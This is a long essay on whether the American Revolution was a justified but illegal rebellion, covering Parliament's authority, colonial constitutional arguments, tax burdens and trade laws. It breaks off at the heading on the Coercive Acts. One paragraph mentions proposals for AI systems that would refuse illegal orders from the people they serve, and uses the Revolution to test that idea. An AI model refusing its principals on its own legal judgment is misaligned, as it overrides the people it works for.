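# The American Revolution as a justified illegal rebellion

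## The case and the terms needed to judge it

The American Revolution was the political conflict and war through which thirteen British colonies on the Atlantic coast of North America left the British Empire and became the United States. The quarrel began after 1763, when Britain emerged from the Seven Years' War against France in possession of Canada and deeply in debt. Parliament tried to make the colonies pay part of the cost of the troops Britain kept there. The colonists, who elected no members of Parliament, petitioned, boycotted British goods and sometimes rioted. In December 1773 men in Boston threw a cargo of taxed tea into the harbour, and Parliament replied by closing the port and rewriting the government of Massachusetts. Fighting broke out in April 1775. On 4 July 1776 a congress of delegates from the thirteen colonies adopted the Declaration of Independence, and Britain recognised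 the new country in 1783.

Under the law that British courts applied, the American revolutionaries were rebels. Making war on the king was treason, and the penalty was death. On 23 August 1775, George III formally declared in *A Proclamation, For suppressing Rebellion and Sedition* (The National Archives) that many of his American subjects had "proceeded to an open and avowed Rebellion".

Most Americans today are glad that the colonies declared independence. YouGov polled 2,093 adult citizens in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the Revolution 250 years later*, and 78% called the declaration a good thing, while 1% called it bad. The British are less enthusiastic but not hostile. In YouGov's *The British public hold a negative view of the United States currently* (2026), 39% thought American independence a good thing, 26% neither good nor bad, and 10% bad.

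"A good thing" is a looser verdict than "right", and much looser than "lawful". A person can welcome the existence of the United States and still doubt that anyone should have killed for it. The American poll has some sign of this. There 80% agreed with the Declaration that a people may alter or abolish a government that destroys their rights, and 62% found it very acceptable that colonists had petitioned Parliament, but only 37% said the same of shooting at British soldiers who came to seize colonial weapons. (Others may have found the shooting somewhat acceptable, so the 37% is a floor.)

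### Four questions

The familiar verdict, that the founders broke the law and were right to, rests on several judgments that can come apart.

Lawyers still debate whether the rebellion was illegal, though partly for fun. Barristers of Gray's Inn, one of the London societies to which English barristers belong, debated the legality of the Declaration with an American team in Philadelphia in 2011 and in London in 2014. Haller (2015), in *Magna Carta Saves Legality of the Declaration of Independence*, recalls the London debate as a member of the American side. The British speakers insisted that the question was only whether the rebellion broke the colonists' existing duty of allegiance, not whether it was justified. They treated a joke traditionally credited to Benjamin Franklin, about the signers hanging together or hanging separately, as a confession. The mostly British audience still voted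 against illegality, as an all-American audience had in 2011. These votes don't settle the question of eighteenth-century law, but the British team was right to separate legality from justification, which neither side had done in Philadelphia. In the summaries printed in the BBC's *Is the US Declaration of Independence illegal?*, the Americans defend legality with a moral argument that appeals to natural law and the end of allegiance under tyranny. The British add that the colonists' grievances were too trivial to justify secession, which has no bearing on whether it was lawful. The strictly legal answer depends on whether Parliament had authority over the colonies to begin with.

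Whether British rule was tyrannical depends on whether tyranny means grave harm or power that the governed cannot check. A modest duty on tea hardly counts as grave harm, but under the second definition the size of the duty matters very little.

The use of force needs its own justification. Even people under a bad government may be obliged to try further petitions and boycotts before they start a war, and a war that kills thousands requires a proportionately serious grievance.

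The rebels' own conduct may have undermined their case. Many of them held people in slavery. They also wanted land that belonged to Native nations, and they bullied neighbours who would not join them.

Anyone who calls the Revolution a justified illegal rebellion has to hold that it broke the law, that British rule was bad enough to warrant removal, that arms were a permissible means, and that the wrongs the rebels did to others do not defeat the justification. People can reject the verdict by denying any one of these claims, so they may reject it for very different reasons. An Anglican clergyman of 1775 might do so because he thought the king's government mild, a modern reader because she thinks slaveholders had no standing to complain of oppression, and an American lawyer because he thinks the rebels were entirely right and broke no valid law.

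Since 2022, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed AI systems that would refuse to act illegally even when the people they serve order them to. The American Revolution is an awkward case for that proposal, because it seems such a system would have had to refuse to help rebels whom most people now admire.

### Crown, Parliament and colony

The Crown is the office of the monarch, together with the ministers and officials who act in the monarch's name. George III had been king since 1760. He governed through ministers who needed the support of Parliament, which had two houses, the Lords and the Commons. Most of the Lords inherited their seats, while a minority of men in Britain elected the Commons. A bill that both houses passed and the king approved became a statute, and no British court could strike it down.

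The colonies had grown up under the Crown, each with its own government that resembled a small version of Britain's. Blackstone, in *Of the Countries Subject to the Laws of England*, part of his lectures on English law published in the 1760s, sorted the colonies into three kinds. In a provincial or royal colony, the governor's commission and instructions from the king served as the constitution. In a proprietary colony, the Crown had granted the powers of government to a private owner, such as the Penn family in Pennsylvania. A charter colony rested on a written grant from the Crown that set up a government and listed its powers, much as a charter of incorporation does for a town or a company. When the war began, there were eight royal colonies, three proprietary ones (Pennsylvania, Maryland and Delaware) and two, Connecticut and Rhode Island, that elected their own governors under seventeenth-century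 charters. Massachusetts, counted among the eight, had both a charter and a governor appointed by the king.

A royal governor was the king's deputy. He carried out instructions from London, usually from the Board of Trade, and worked with a council that doubled as the upper house of the legislature. In most royal colonies, the Crown appointed the council too. Every colony also had an assembly, which was the lower house. Selesky points out in *Royal Government in America* that in the royal colonies, the white male electorate for the assembly was larger and broader than any in Britain.

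The assembly drafted a bill and the council agreed to it. The governor could then veto it, or approve it and send it to London, where the king's Privy Council could still cancel it. The Crown therefore had formal control over legislation, but the assemblies voted the money, including in many colonies the salaries of the governor and the judges, and a governor who crossed his assembly could go unpaid. Selesky describes a century of struggle in which the assemblies did best in wartime, when governors badly needed funds.

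A Virginia case shows that the king could cancel a colonial law but a local jury could still limit the practical effect. In 1758 the tobacco crop was poor and the price had risen to six pence a pound. Virginia paid its clergy in tobacco, so the assembly passed a law that let taxpayers pay them two pence a pound instead for one year. The clergy complained to London, the king cancelled the law, and they sued for what they had lost. According to *The American Revolution, A Chronology, 1763-1783* (Sheridan, 1975), a young lawyer named Patrick Henry told the court in 1763 that the Crown had no authority to cancel colonial statutes, and the jury of twelve Virginians awarded the plaintiff one penny.

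Nobody had settled Parliament's place in colonial government. Early in the eighteenth century, colonial leaders asked for a legal definition of their assemblies' powers, but ministers were busy with European wars, according to the textbook chapter *The American Revolution*, and many colonists took their silence for consent. They came to see the assembly in Virginia or Massachusetts as the equivalent of Parliament in England, but the Crown and Parliament never accepted this view.

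### Legality, legitimacy and the right of revolution

An act is legal if it accords with the law in force, as the authorities entitled to apply that law would read it. The men who emptied 342 chests of tea into Boston harbour acted illegally because they destroyed a company's property, whether or not Parliament had any right to tax tea. In an empire, it matters which authorities read the law. Blackstone held that a colony's own courts first decided which English laws were in force there, but that the king in council, in London, could correct them. Even so, as the Virginia clergy found, a local jury could give the colonial reading practical effect.

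Legitimacy is the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes an effective authority, which claims that right and mostly gets obedience, from a legitimate one, which has it. Legitimacy also differs from legality. In October 1774 the Massachusetts house of representatives met in defiance of the royal governor, General Thomas Gage, renamed itself a Provincial Congress and set up a committee with power to call out the militia. Gage's commission from the king made his authority legal, but it did not settle whether he or the Congress had the right to rule.

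Legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, at least in the philosopher John Rawls's view, because a government with the right to rule may still pass an unjust tax. Legitimacy also differs from popularity, although the sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if its people had faith in it. In Weber's sense, British rule lost its legitimacy across much of Massachusetts in 1774 simply because people stopped believing in it. Counting opinions cannot settle the moral question of whether they were right to stop.

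The right of revolution is the claimed moral right of a people to remove a government that has become destructive of their rights. A familiar example to the colonists was the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and 1689, in which English politicians drove out King James II and gave the throne to William and Mary. John Locke's theory of the right, the best known, holds that government has power in trust to protect natural rights. When it breaks that trust, power returns to the people, who may defend themselves by force. Immanuel Kant denied that any such right could exist, because people who resist the highest lawgiver substitute their own judgment of their rights for that of a common judge.

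The right of revolution is a moral right, and Blackstone explained why it could hardly be a legal one. He allowed that Locke's conclusion might be just in theory, but argued that a people that takes back its power dissolves the government and repeals every existing law, which no legal system can provide for. So long as the constitution lasted, he concluded, the power of Parliament was "absolute and without control". A defender of the rebels can accept all of this. If the law never contains a right to overthrow the lawgiver, almost any revolution will be illegal, so its illegality is weak evidence that it was wrong.

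"Rebellion" can also be a neutral term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* uses it for the rejection of a government's entire authority, whereas resistance may target a single law or policy. Secession is rebellion that creates a new state from part of the old one's territory, so the Americans were, strictly speaking, secessionists. This definition of rebellion fits poorly with the dates of Britain's declarations. Parliament declared Massachusetts in rebellion in February 1775, and the king extended the charge in August. But that December, with its army camped around Boston, the Continental Congress still professed allegiance to the king while denying it to Parliament. The Americans did not reject British authority entirely until the spring and summer of 1776.

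This complicates the names of the two parties. A patriot was a colonist who supported resistance to Britain, and a loyalist was one who stayed loyal to the Crown, but for most of 1775 a good many patriots would have called themselves loyal too. "Patriot" was also the rebels' own flattering name for themselves, and it has stuck. Families could be divided. Benjamin Franklin helped to draft the Declaration of Independence, while his son William, the last royal governor of New Jersey, tried to organise loyalists to fight against it. Many other colonists avoided taking sides.

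### Timeline, 1763 to 1783

Any starting date is a little arbitrary, as Sheridan concedes. John Adams, for example, once traced the controversy to a 1761 dispute over customs officers' search warrants. Most of the dates below follow Sheridan's chronology, written for the Congressional Research Service. The exceptions include the date of the Quebec Act, which Sheridan puts a month too early. The correct date comes from Our American Revolution's *The Coercive Acts*.

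- 10 February 1763: Britain, France and Spain signed the Treaty of Paris, which ended the Seven Years' War.
- 7 October 1763: George III closed the land west of the Appalachian mountains to settlers.
- April 1764: Parliament passed the Sugar Act, a customs law meant to raise revenue in America.
- 22 March 1765: Parliament passed the Stamp Act, its first direct tax on the colonies.
- October 1765: Delegates from nine colonies met in New York to protest against the Stamp Act.
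- 18 March 1766: Parliament repealed the Stamp Act and passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted its power over the colonies in all cases.
- 29 June 1767: Parliament put the Townshend duties on glass, lead, paint, paper and tea.
- 1 October 1768: Two regiments of British infantry landed in Boston.
- 5 March 1770: Soldiers fired into a Boston crowd and killed five people.
- 12 April 1770: Parliament repealed the Townshend duties, except the one on tea.
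- 9 June 1772: Rhode Islanders burned the customs schooner *Gaspee*.
- 10 May 1773: Parliament passed the Tea Act, which let the East India Company sell tea directly in America.
- 16 December 1773: Bostonians destroyed the company's tea.
- 31 March to 2 June 1774: Parliament passed the four Coercive Acts.
- 22 June 1774: The Quebec Act extended Canada south to the Ohio river.
- 5 September 1774: The First Continental Congress met in Philadelphia.
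- 9 February 1775: Parliament declared Massachusetts in rebellion.
- 19 April 1775: British troops and militia fought at Lexington and Concord.
- 15 June 1775: Congress gave George Washington command of its army.
- 5 July 1775: Congress adopted the Olive Branch Petition, a last appeal to the king.
- 23 August 1775: George III proclaimed the colonies in rebellion.
- November 1775: Lord Dunmore, royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to enslaved men who left rebel masters to fight for the king.
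- December 1775: Parliament closed the colonies to all trade.
- 10 January 1776: Thomas Paine published *Common Sense*, a pamphlet for independence.
- 2 July 1776: Congress voted for independence.
- 4 July 1776: Congress adopted the Declaration.
- 6 February 1778: France made an alliance with the United States.
- 19 October 1781: A British army surrendered at Yorktown, Virginia.
- 3 September 1783: Britain recognised American independence in a second Treaty of Paris.

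## 1764 to 1774: did Parliament have lawful authority over the colonies?

When Parliament set out to raise money from the colonies in 1764, everyone accepted that it was the supreme legislature of Great Britain, but people disagreed about what made it supreme and how far its power reached. Blackstone taught parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that Parliament can make any law and that no court or colony can set its acts aside. Many colonists, and some people in Britain, believed in an older customary constitution, in which long practice, charters and consent limit what even Parliament may lawfully do. Britain had no written constitution that settled which view was correct, and no court had the power to decide.

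### Virtual representation

Thomas Whately, the Treasury official who drafted the Stamp Act, defended the government's plans in a 1765 pamphlet, available from Teaching American History as *The Regulations Lately Made*. He accepted that no British subject should pay a tax without the consent of his representatives and argued that the colonists had given that consent, so his case did not rest on Parliament's sovereignty alone.

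Whately pointed out that nine-tenths of the people of Britain elected nobody, because the right to vote depended on owning certain kinds of property and living in certain places. Leeds, Birmingham and Manchester, each larger than any town in America, chose no members of the Commons, though Parliament still taxed Manchester. Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, chose two. Whately argued that every member represented the commons of Great Britain as a whole, whoever had elected him. On this view, the people of Boston had virtual representation just as the people of Manchester did.

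He also rejected the view that the colonies could obey Parliament's laws but refuse its taxes, because every law needed the consent of representatives. If the lack of elected members freed Americans from a stamp tax, it also freed them from the Acts of Trade and Navigation, an exemption the colonies had never claimed. They had also paid taxes to Parliament before. Since the reign of Charles II, Parliament had taxed sugar and tobacco shipped from one colony to another. Under Queen Anne, it had given the colonies a post office through a statute that openly described the rates as revenue, and some of the money went to a war in Europe.

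The best reply came the same year from Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, whose *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* called virtual representation "a mere cobweb, spread to catch the unwary". He agreed with Whately that the tax was valid only if the colonists were virtually represented, because in the preamble to the Stamp Act the Commons professed to "give and grant" the colonists' money, and people cannot give what belongs to somebody else.

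Dulany allowed that virtual representation made some sense in Britain. A Manchester merchant could acquire the right to vote, as many had, and his friends and relations included electors, so a tax that ruined him would hurt them too. If Parliament did not tax him, nobody would. An American, by contrast, could vote for Parliament only by leaving America. He already paid taxes to his own assembly, and a tax on the colonies might not affect a single British elector. Acts that injured the colonies might even become popular in Britain, since British taxpayers would expect the acts to ease their own burden.

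Dulany clearly won the argument over representation. Whately had shown that many Britons lacked a vote, but the colonists' complaint was that the people taxing them would pay none of the tax. Dulany also found a medieval precedent. When Edward III wanted English people who owned land in Ireland to help defend it, he told the women among them to send deputies to consent on their behalf.

Dulany had more trouble with Whately's list of earlier taxes. He argued that Parliament could regulate the empire's trade without the colonists' consent, and that a duty was sometimes the proper way to do it, but that Parliament could not impose an internal tax "for the single purpose of revenue". This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, since a duty on molasses can discourage smuggling, protect West Indian planters and raise revenue at once. Dulany expected the stronger side to decide any doubtful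 cases.

### Void laws that subjects must obey

The early writers against parliamentary taxation were more cautious about disobedience than their principles might suggest. In *The Rights of the British Colonies Asserted and Proved* (1764), the Boston lawyer James Otis argued that taxing people without their consent violated natural law, and that an act of Parliament against natural law was void. Parliament could no more make such an act valid than it could make two and two equal five. A modern American lawyer would conclude that nobody had to pay, but Otis concluded that the colonists "must and ought to yield obedience" until Parliament saw its error and repealed the act. They could refuse a tax that the Crown imposed alone, but not one that Parliament imposed. He called the king, Lords and Commons the "uncontrollable legislative power" throughout the dominions. He wanted them to give the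 colonists seats in the Commons, in addition to the colonial assemblies.

Dulany, another leading opponent of these taxes, likewise denied that Parliament had a constitutional right to impose the tax, but he still recommended obeying the law while it lasted.

The delegates to the Stamp Act Congress in New York were vaguer. In *Resolutions of the Stamp Act Congress, 19 October 1765* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024), they acknowledged "all due Subordination" to Parliament without saying how much was due. They then declared that only the colonists' own legislatures could constitutionally tax them, and that the colonists could not be represented in the Commons because of where they lived, which ruled out Otis's remedy. They were more cautious about trade, complaining that Parliament's new restrictions would leave the colonists unable to buy British goods but not calling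 the restrictions unlawful.

### "In all cases whatsoever"

Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in March 1766, after riots and boycotts in America, and passed the Declaratory Act the same day. The act, as reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Declaratory Act*, declared that Parliament had, and of right ought to have, full power to make laws binding the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". It also declared "utterly null and void" every colonial resolution that denied or questioned this power. Its general wording came from a 1719 act about Ireland, according to the reference article *Declaratory Act*. The main clause does not mention taxes, but the preamble accuses the colonial assemblies of having claimed, "against law", the sole right to impose them.

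The Declaratory Act is nearly worthless as evidence of what the law was. A declaratory statute purports to state existing law. Parliament did not need the act if it was already sovereign over the colonies, and it could not become sovereign by declaring that it was. The resolutions passed in New York are no better as evidence, because each legislature had judged its own case.

The compromise also rested on a misunderstanding that Benjamin Franklin had encouraged. In February 1766 he told the Commons that Americans objected only to internal taxes such as stamps and would accept duties on trade. The historian Edmund Morgan called this testimony "a dangerous piece of deception". The Stamp Act Congress had denied Parliament's right to tax the colonies, with no exception for duties. When Parliament tried import duties in 1767, the colonists objected to those too.

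### Hutchinson's dilemma

Thomas Hutchinson, the royal governor of Massachusetts in 1773, came from an old colonial family and had written the colony's history. The Crown had decided to pay the colony's judges out of royal revenues, which made them independent of the assembly, and in November 1772 the Boston town meeting sent a protest to the other towns. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 1* explains that Hutchinson believed the principles in this protest would lead to total separation from Britain if nobody refuted them. He was sure he could refute them, so on 6 January 1773, without instructions from London, he called both houses of the legislature together and explained the constitution to them.

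In the speech, which appears in Teaching American History's *Exchange Between Governor Thomas Hutchinson and the House of Representatives*, Hutchinson argued first from custom. He said that the colony's founders had expected to remain under Parliament, that the colony's juries and judges had applied acts of Parliament, and that hardly anyone had objected until seven or eight years earlier. The charter allowed the colony to make laws "not repugnant to the laws of England", and he took the laws of England to include any statute that Parliament made expressly for the colonies. The charter also promised the settlers the liberties of natural-born subjects, but in his view this meant only that they would not become foreigners by moving. He argued that an Englishman who chose to live where he could not vote for Parliament had given up that right for the time being and could recover it by going home.

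Hutchinson finished by saying that he knew of "no line that can be drawn" between the supremacy of Parliament and the total independence of the colonies. He argued that one state could not contain two independent legislatures. Even under one king, they would make two governments, as in England and Scotland before their union. He assumed that his listeners would not want independence and would therefore accept Parliament's supremacy.

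The House of Representatives agreed that such a line would be difficult to draw, but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that without a line, the colonies were either "the vassals of the Parliament" or totally independent of it. The settlers who accepted the charter could not have meant to become vassals, the House reasoned, so they must have meant to be independent. England and Scotland had been two states with one king, and the members thought Britain and Massachusetts could live happily on the same terms.

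Samuel Adams had drafted this answer, but the committee wanted more law in it and sent for his cousin John, who was not a member of the House. John later recalled crossing out the most eloquent passages and adding legal authorities. In *Reply of the House to Hutchinson's First Message*, John Adams distinguished the king's realm from his dominions. The realm, he argued, was the kingdom itself, which Parliament represented and governed. The colonies were foreign territory that the king had acquired and granted out by charter, and no one had ever annexed them to the realm. Adams noted that appeals from Massachusetts courts went to the king in council and never to the House of Lords. He also cited an example from Hutchinson's own history. After Parliament passed its first trade laws for America under Charles II, the Massachusetts assembly replied that the laws of England "did not reach America",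 and then passed its own law requiring people to obey the trade laws.

Some of the evidence was bad. The House reported that Charles I had refused his assent to a fishing bill on the ground that the colonies lay outside Parliament's jurisdiction, but the Society's editors point out that no such bill ever passed Parliament. In 1621, servants of James I did tell the Commons that it was not fit to make laws there for countries not yet annexed to the Crown. That is a precedent of a kind, but it was only one side's position in a dispute, and the Commons kept trying to pass the bill.

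The House also had trouble explaining the colonies' past obedience to Parliament. If colonial courts had applied acts of Parliament, the members said, they had done so through "Inattention or Error in Judgment". But the House itself appealed to custom, which made this contrary practice hard to dismiss. Hutchinson complained, fairly enough in the editors' opinion, that the House had ignored the passages in his history where earlier assemblies expressly acknowledged Parliament's authority. He added that the realm and its dependencies formed one dominion, and that no king could detach part of it on his own to create a separate government.

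The colony's council looked for a middle way. Its members disclaimed independence and would not presume to fix the exact limits of Parliament's authority, but they thought it did not extend to taxation. Hutchinson answered that their attempt only showed how impracticable it was to draw a line (part of his reply is in the University of Wisconsin's *Week 8*).

Both Hutchinson and the House assumed, questionably, that the power to legislate for Massachusetts could not be divided. For most of a century Parliament had regulated the colonies' trade while the assemblies levied their taxes, and the United States later adopted a constitution that divides legislative power between Congress and the states. But such a division needs an arbiter whom both sides accept, and the British empire did not have one.

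In practice, Hutchinson fared worse than the House. The House still called George III "our rightful Sovereign" and said it would not propose a line between Parliament's supreme authority and colonial independence without the consent of the other colonies "in Congress". It then had the speeches and answers printed and a copy sent to every town clerk in Massachusetts. Hutchinson had told the province to choose between submission and separation, and many of his readers had already ruled out submission.

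### Tied to the king alone

By 1774 other colonists were stating the same theory without the hesitation. James Wilson, a Pennsylvania lawyer, argued that Parliament had no power over the colonies, for trade or taxes or anything else, in *Considerations on the Nature and Extent of the Legislative Authority*, which he wrote in 1768 and published in 1774. He accepted Whately's point that consent mattered to all laws alike, but drew the opposite conclusion.

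Wilson distinguished two duties that British lawyers usually treated as one. He argued that subjects owed the king allegiance in return for protection, but owed Parliament obedience only because their representatives sat there. Americans had the king's protection but no representatives in Parliament, so they owed allegiance to the king but no obedience to Parliament. Wilson saw the parts of the empire as distinct states under a single Crown. He thought the king could hold them together by vetoing conflicting laws, and could probably regulate their trade, much as he regulated trade with foreign countries by treaty.

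Wilson cited case law. Under Richard III, all the judges of England met and held that English statutes did not bind the people of Ireland, because Ireland sent no members to Parliament. In 1693 the court of King's Bench held that an English statute against the sale of offices was not in force in Jamaica. He acknowledged that judges in later cases had said an English statute could bind Ireland if it named Ireland, and that they seemed to accept the same exception for America. He called this a passing remark that the judges had not needed to make, and said it rested on a right of conquest that nobody could claim over English settlers.

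However, the exception for statutes that name the colonies damages Wilson's argument. Blackstone would have agreed that ordinary English statutes did not automatically apply in the colonies. But the Stamp Act named the colonies, and Wilson had no case in which a court had held such an act void.

Thomas Jefferson relied less on cases in *A Summary View of the Rights of British America*, which he wrote in the summer of 1774 as proposed instructions for Virginia's delegates to the First Continental Congress. He argued that the Saxons had left the forests of northern Europe and settled in Britain, and no one supposed that their old country could still make laws for them. He said the English who settled America had used the same natural right to leave, then chosen to keep the same king, who was now the only link between the parts of the empire. Jefferson therefore asked George III to veto acts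 of Parliament that injured the colonies, although no monarch had vetoed a parliamentary bill since 1708.

### The historians' quarrel

Modern scholars have also disagreed. In 1923 Charles McIlwain argued in *The American Revolution: A Constitutional Interpretation* that the colonists had the stronger legal case. He relied on the distinction between realm and dominions and on the long Irish resistance to English statutes. In his account, Parliament first claimed to rule the dominions in 1649, after it had executed Charles I and abolished the monarchy, so the claim itself originated in a revolution. Wilson had noted in a footnote that the Commons began to interfere in colonial affairs mostly while the king was in exile. Robert Livingston Schuyler replied in 1929 that Parliament had legislated for lands outside the realm, including Ireland, long before 1649, and that the British case was overwhelming.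 Most historians sided with Schuyler for nearly fifty years, until Black's *Constitution of Empire* (1976) challenged his reading and restated the colonists' case.

John Phillip Reid, a legal historian at New York University, returned to the constitutional side of the Revolution after earlier scholars had explained it by economic conflict or ideology. He read the petitions and resolutions of the period as serious legal argument, according to Law & Liberty's *John Phillip Reid's Constitutional Achievement*. He concluded that eighteenth-century Britain had two constitutions at the same time, and described the constitution as being in "a state of polarity", a phrase that appears in Law & Liberty's *The Contest for Constitutional Liberty*. A lawyer of the 1760s could defend either the customary constitution or parliamentary sovereignty with good authority.

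Greene argued in *The Constitutional Origins of the American Revolution* that each colony had developed its own constitution, distinct from Britain's, and that the British refusal to accept the colonists' understanding of these constitutions was the critical step towards revolution. His evidence is the kind of practice that Selesky describes in the assemblies' struggles with royal governors. The Historical Association's review, *The Constitutional Origins of the American Revolution*, presents the book as a challenge to historians who assume that Britain had the law on its side. Samuelson, in *Blackstone and the Causes of the American Revolution*, adds that Blackstone's doctrine of sovereignty caused trouble just when London was trying to reform the empire. Earlier officials had been able to leave the tension between colonial liberty and imperial government unresolved, but this became much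 harder after the Seven Years' War.

Reid and Greene argue persuasively that the colonists had a real legal case and did not invent it to avoid a tax. They are less helpful on whether Parliament or the colonists were right. If two constitutions were in force, each supported by respectable authorities, there may have been no correct legal answer.

Eric Nelson, a political theorist at Harvard, focuses more on the colonists' appeal to the king. He calls the Revolution "a rebellion in favor of royal power", a phrase from his 2014 book that First Things' *Royalist Revolution* quotes. He told the Harvard Gazette in 2014 that the patriots saw Parliament as the tyrant and urged George III to revive powers that no monarch had used for almost a century. Jefferson's request for a royal veto fits this view well, as does the colonists' interest in recently printed accounts of the parliamentary debates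 of the 1620s. In these accounts, the Stuart kings denied that Parliament had any jurisdiction over the colonies. The New York Review of Books reports that Nelson sees this as strong historical support for the American theory.

Not everyone at the time saw the colonists as royalists. Nelson himself discusses John Wilkes, the radical London politician, who compared them to John Hampden, famous for resisting Charles I's attempt to tax without Parliament. Wilson does not fit the royalist description neatly either. Nelson (2019) treats him as an exception among American defenders of executive power because he never gave up the Whig version of English history, in which the Commons were the ancient guardians of liberty.

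The royalist argument also had a drawback in British law. After 1688 the English made sure no king could govern without Parliament, but a king with a separate American revenue might have been able to do so. George III did not want that role and thought he was defending the rights of Parliament.

### What was illegal, and for whom

Whether resisting the statutes was illegal depends on which constitution one applies. A merchant who cleared his ship without stamped papers in 1766 broke the law if Parliament was sovereign. Under the customary constitution, the tax was void and he broke no law, although Otis would have told him to pay it and petition. The same theory would not excuse a man who wrecked an official's house, because the colonies had their own laws against destroying property.

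The two sides also disagreed about who was entitled to apply the law. No judge at Westminster would have held a tax statute void. In Massachusetts, grand jurors had declined to indict people Hutchinson wanted to prosecute, and the House told him the jurors were "the constitutional Judges of these Matters".

Independence is harder to defend as lawful, partly because of the colonists' own theory. They had answered the charge of disloyalty by insisting on their allegiance to the king. Wilson wrote that an Englishman who moved abroad would owe the king as much allegiance in twenty years as he did now, and that Americans who broke their allegiance were liable to punishment. A colonist could use this argument against the Stamp Act or the tea duty, but hardly to renounce George III in July 1776.

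Wilson left the colonists one possible ground for renouncing the king. If subjects owed allegiance in return for protection, a king who made war on them might release them from it. Congress would make this argument in 1776, but it required subjects to decide for themselves that the king had broken the bond, and no British court recognised such a power. The colonists therefore had a serious legal defence for resisting Parliament's statutes, but a much weaker one for leaving the king.

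## 1763 to 1775: was British rule tyranny?

Tyranny can mean oppression, or grave harm, which is judged by what Britain took from the colonists and did to them. It can also mean arbitrary power, which the governed cannot check however mildly it is used. Judging British rule by that meaning requires asking what Britain could have done to the colonists and who could have stopped it. Arguments about the Revolution often stall because one person shows that the taxes were low and the other replies that the patriots never claimed they were high.

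### What the colonists paid

The colonists' taxes were very low. A table in Palmer's *The Age of the Democratic Revolution* (1959) puts taxes per head in 1765 at 26 shillings in Great Britain, between six and seven shillings in Ireland, one shilling (12 pence) in Massachusetts and five pence in Virginia. Figures like these are revenue divided by population, so they don't show the difference between rich and poor taxpayers. They also leave out costs that never reach a treasury, such as the higher prices colonists paid because of British trade laws.

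In *A Tax Revolt, First and Foremost*, a summary of his long history of colonial taxation, Rabushka puts British tax burdens at "ten or more times" the colonial ones. A passage from the history itself, which Freedom Financial News quotes in *The American colonists never had it so good…*, gives a wider gap. Between 1764 and 1775, nearly two million white colonists paid about 1% of what 8.5 million Britons paid, or roughly a twenty-fifth as much per head. That is close to Palmer's ratio for Massachusetts. Including enslaved people in the head count and adjusting for the colonists' higher incomes would make the colonial burden look lighter still. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, puts taxes at more than 11% of income in England and a fraction of 1% in the colonies, most of it local.

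The assemblies had kept taxes down partly by lending out paper money and spending the interest. Rabushka finds that some colonies levied no direct taxes for decades, and that every colony cut its taxes between 1770 and April 1775. This makes the tea duty of three pence a pound look a little less trivial, though it was still small. On Palmer's figures, the duty on two pounds of tea, six pence, was more than the average Virginian had paid in taxes in all of 1765.

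### What the trade laws cost

The Navigation Acts probably cost the colonists more than the taxes did. These laws reserved the empire's shipping for Britons and colonists. Colonists had to send certain exports, above all tobacco, to Britain first, even when the final buyer was on the Continent. They also had to buy their European and Asian goods through Britain.

Thomas (1965), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of the Effects of British Imperial Policy*, tried to measure this cost by asking how the thirteen colonies would have fared as an independent country while the European empires still restricted trade. For tobacco, he used Amsterdam prices to estimate what planters would have received without the detour through Britain. For imports, he calculated that independent colonists would have paid about 16% less for a sample of two goods, tea and pepper, and applied that figure to other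 foreign goods. He put the total burden at £532,000 in 1770, or $1.24 per inhabitant.

Thomas then subtracted the value of British protection. He added the cost of 5,000 soldiers, roughly the number the United States later needed, to the navy's value to colonial shipping, which he inferred from insurance rates. He estimated that protection was worth 82 cents per person, leaving a net burden of 42 cents.

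Thomas said that he had tried to overstate the burden and understate the benefits, but his navy figure is hard to reconcile with that. He calculated £103,000, then doubled it because a doubling of insurance rates did "not seem unreasonable". Counting the army as a benefit is also doubtful, because many colonists thought the extra troops were there for some purpose other than protecting them, and a service that people do not want does little to offset a tax. Even without the army and with the lower figure for the navy, the net burden is only about a dollar a head.

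How much a dollar mattered depends on colonial incomes. Thomas had used $100 a head, but he admitted this was a guess in his reply to a critic, *British Imperial Policy and the Economic Interpretation of the American Revolution* (1968). The true figure might have been anywhere from $75 to $135. At any income in that range, even the harsher version of his calculation puts the burden at little more than 1% of income. He left out the revenue acts after 1764, the limits on paper money and western land, and the laws against some colonial manufactures because he assumed their direct effects were small.

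Most other economic historians have agreed with him. Marginal Revolution's *How bad were the Navigation Acts really?* (2013) quotes a survey in which nearly 90% of economists and historians accepted that the costs were small. Dissenters include Sawers, who concluded in *The Navigation Acts Revisited* (1992) that the burden was substantial. Thomas agreed with his critic that southern planters bore most of the cost, and suggested that even a small total burden might create a "passionate minority" if it fell on a few groups. This may help explain why some colonists rebelled, but lost profits among the richest planters in America are not grave harm to a people.

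### How well the colonists lived

Free colonists were among the most comfortable people in the world. Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *American Incomes before and after the Revolution*, estimated incomes in 1774 by multiplying the number of people in each occupation by what they earned. The average colonial household had about £78 a year, compared with about £50 in England and Wales. Colonists at every rank except the richest few were better off than their English counterparts. Income was also more equal in America, even with enslaved people included.

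Nobody took a census of the colonies in 1774, so Lindert and Williamson had to fill many gaps in the data. They had population details for seven colonies and assumed that the other six were similar. Business directories and tax lists may have missed more than 30% of households. They used labor participation rates from 1800, and for the rural South they adjusted an earlier sample using records from three North Carolina counties. They also converted colonial incomes at the exchange rate, which ignores differences in the cost of living. Lindert and Williamson (2014) later compared purchasing power in *American Colonial Incomes, 1650-1774* and still put the colonies ahead of Britain from 1700 to 1774.

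A rough check using household incomes gives results close to the Tax Foundation's. A British family of four or five, taxed at 26 shillings a head, would have paid between 10 and 13% of its £50 income. A colonial household of six, taxed at a shilling a head, would have paid about 0.4% of its £78 income.

Leaving the empire did not make the colonists richer, at least at first. Lindert and Williamson found that exports per head from the Lower South fell by about half between around 1770 and the early 1790s. Americans lost the British bounty on indigo, and New England's whale oil, which Britain had once subsidised, now faced prohibitive duties. The war caused much of the damage, so these losses don't measure the value of the empire, but they make it harder to believe that British trade laws had been crushing the colonial economy.

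The colonists may still have been badly governed, because a government can wrong people without making them poor. The laws of 1774, for example, took away things that household finances don't measure.

### The Coercive Acts

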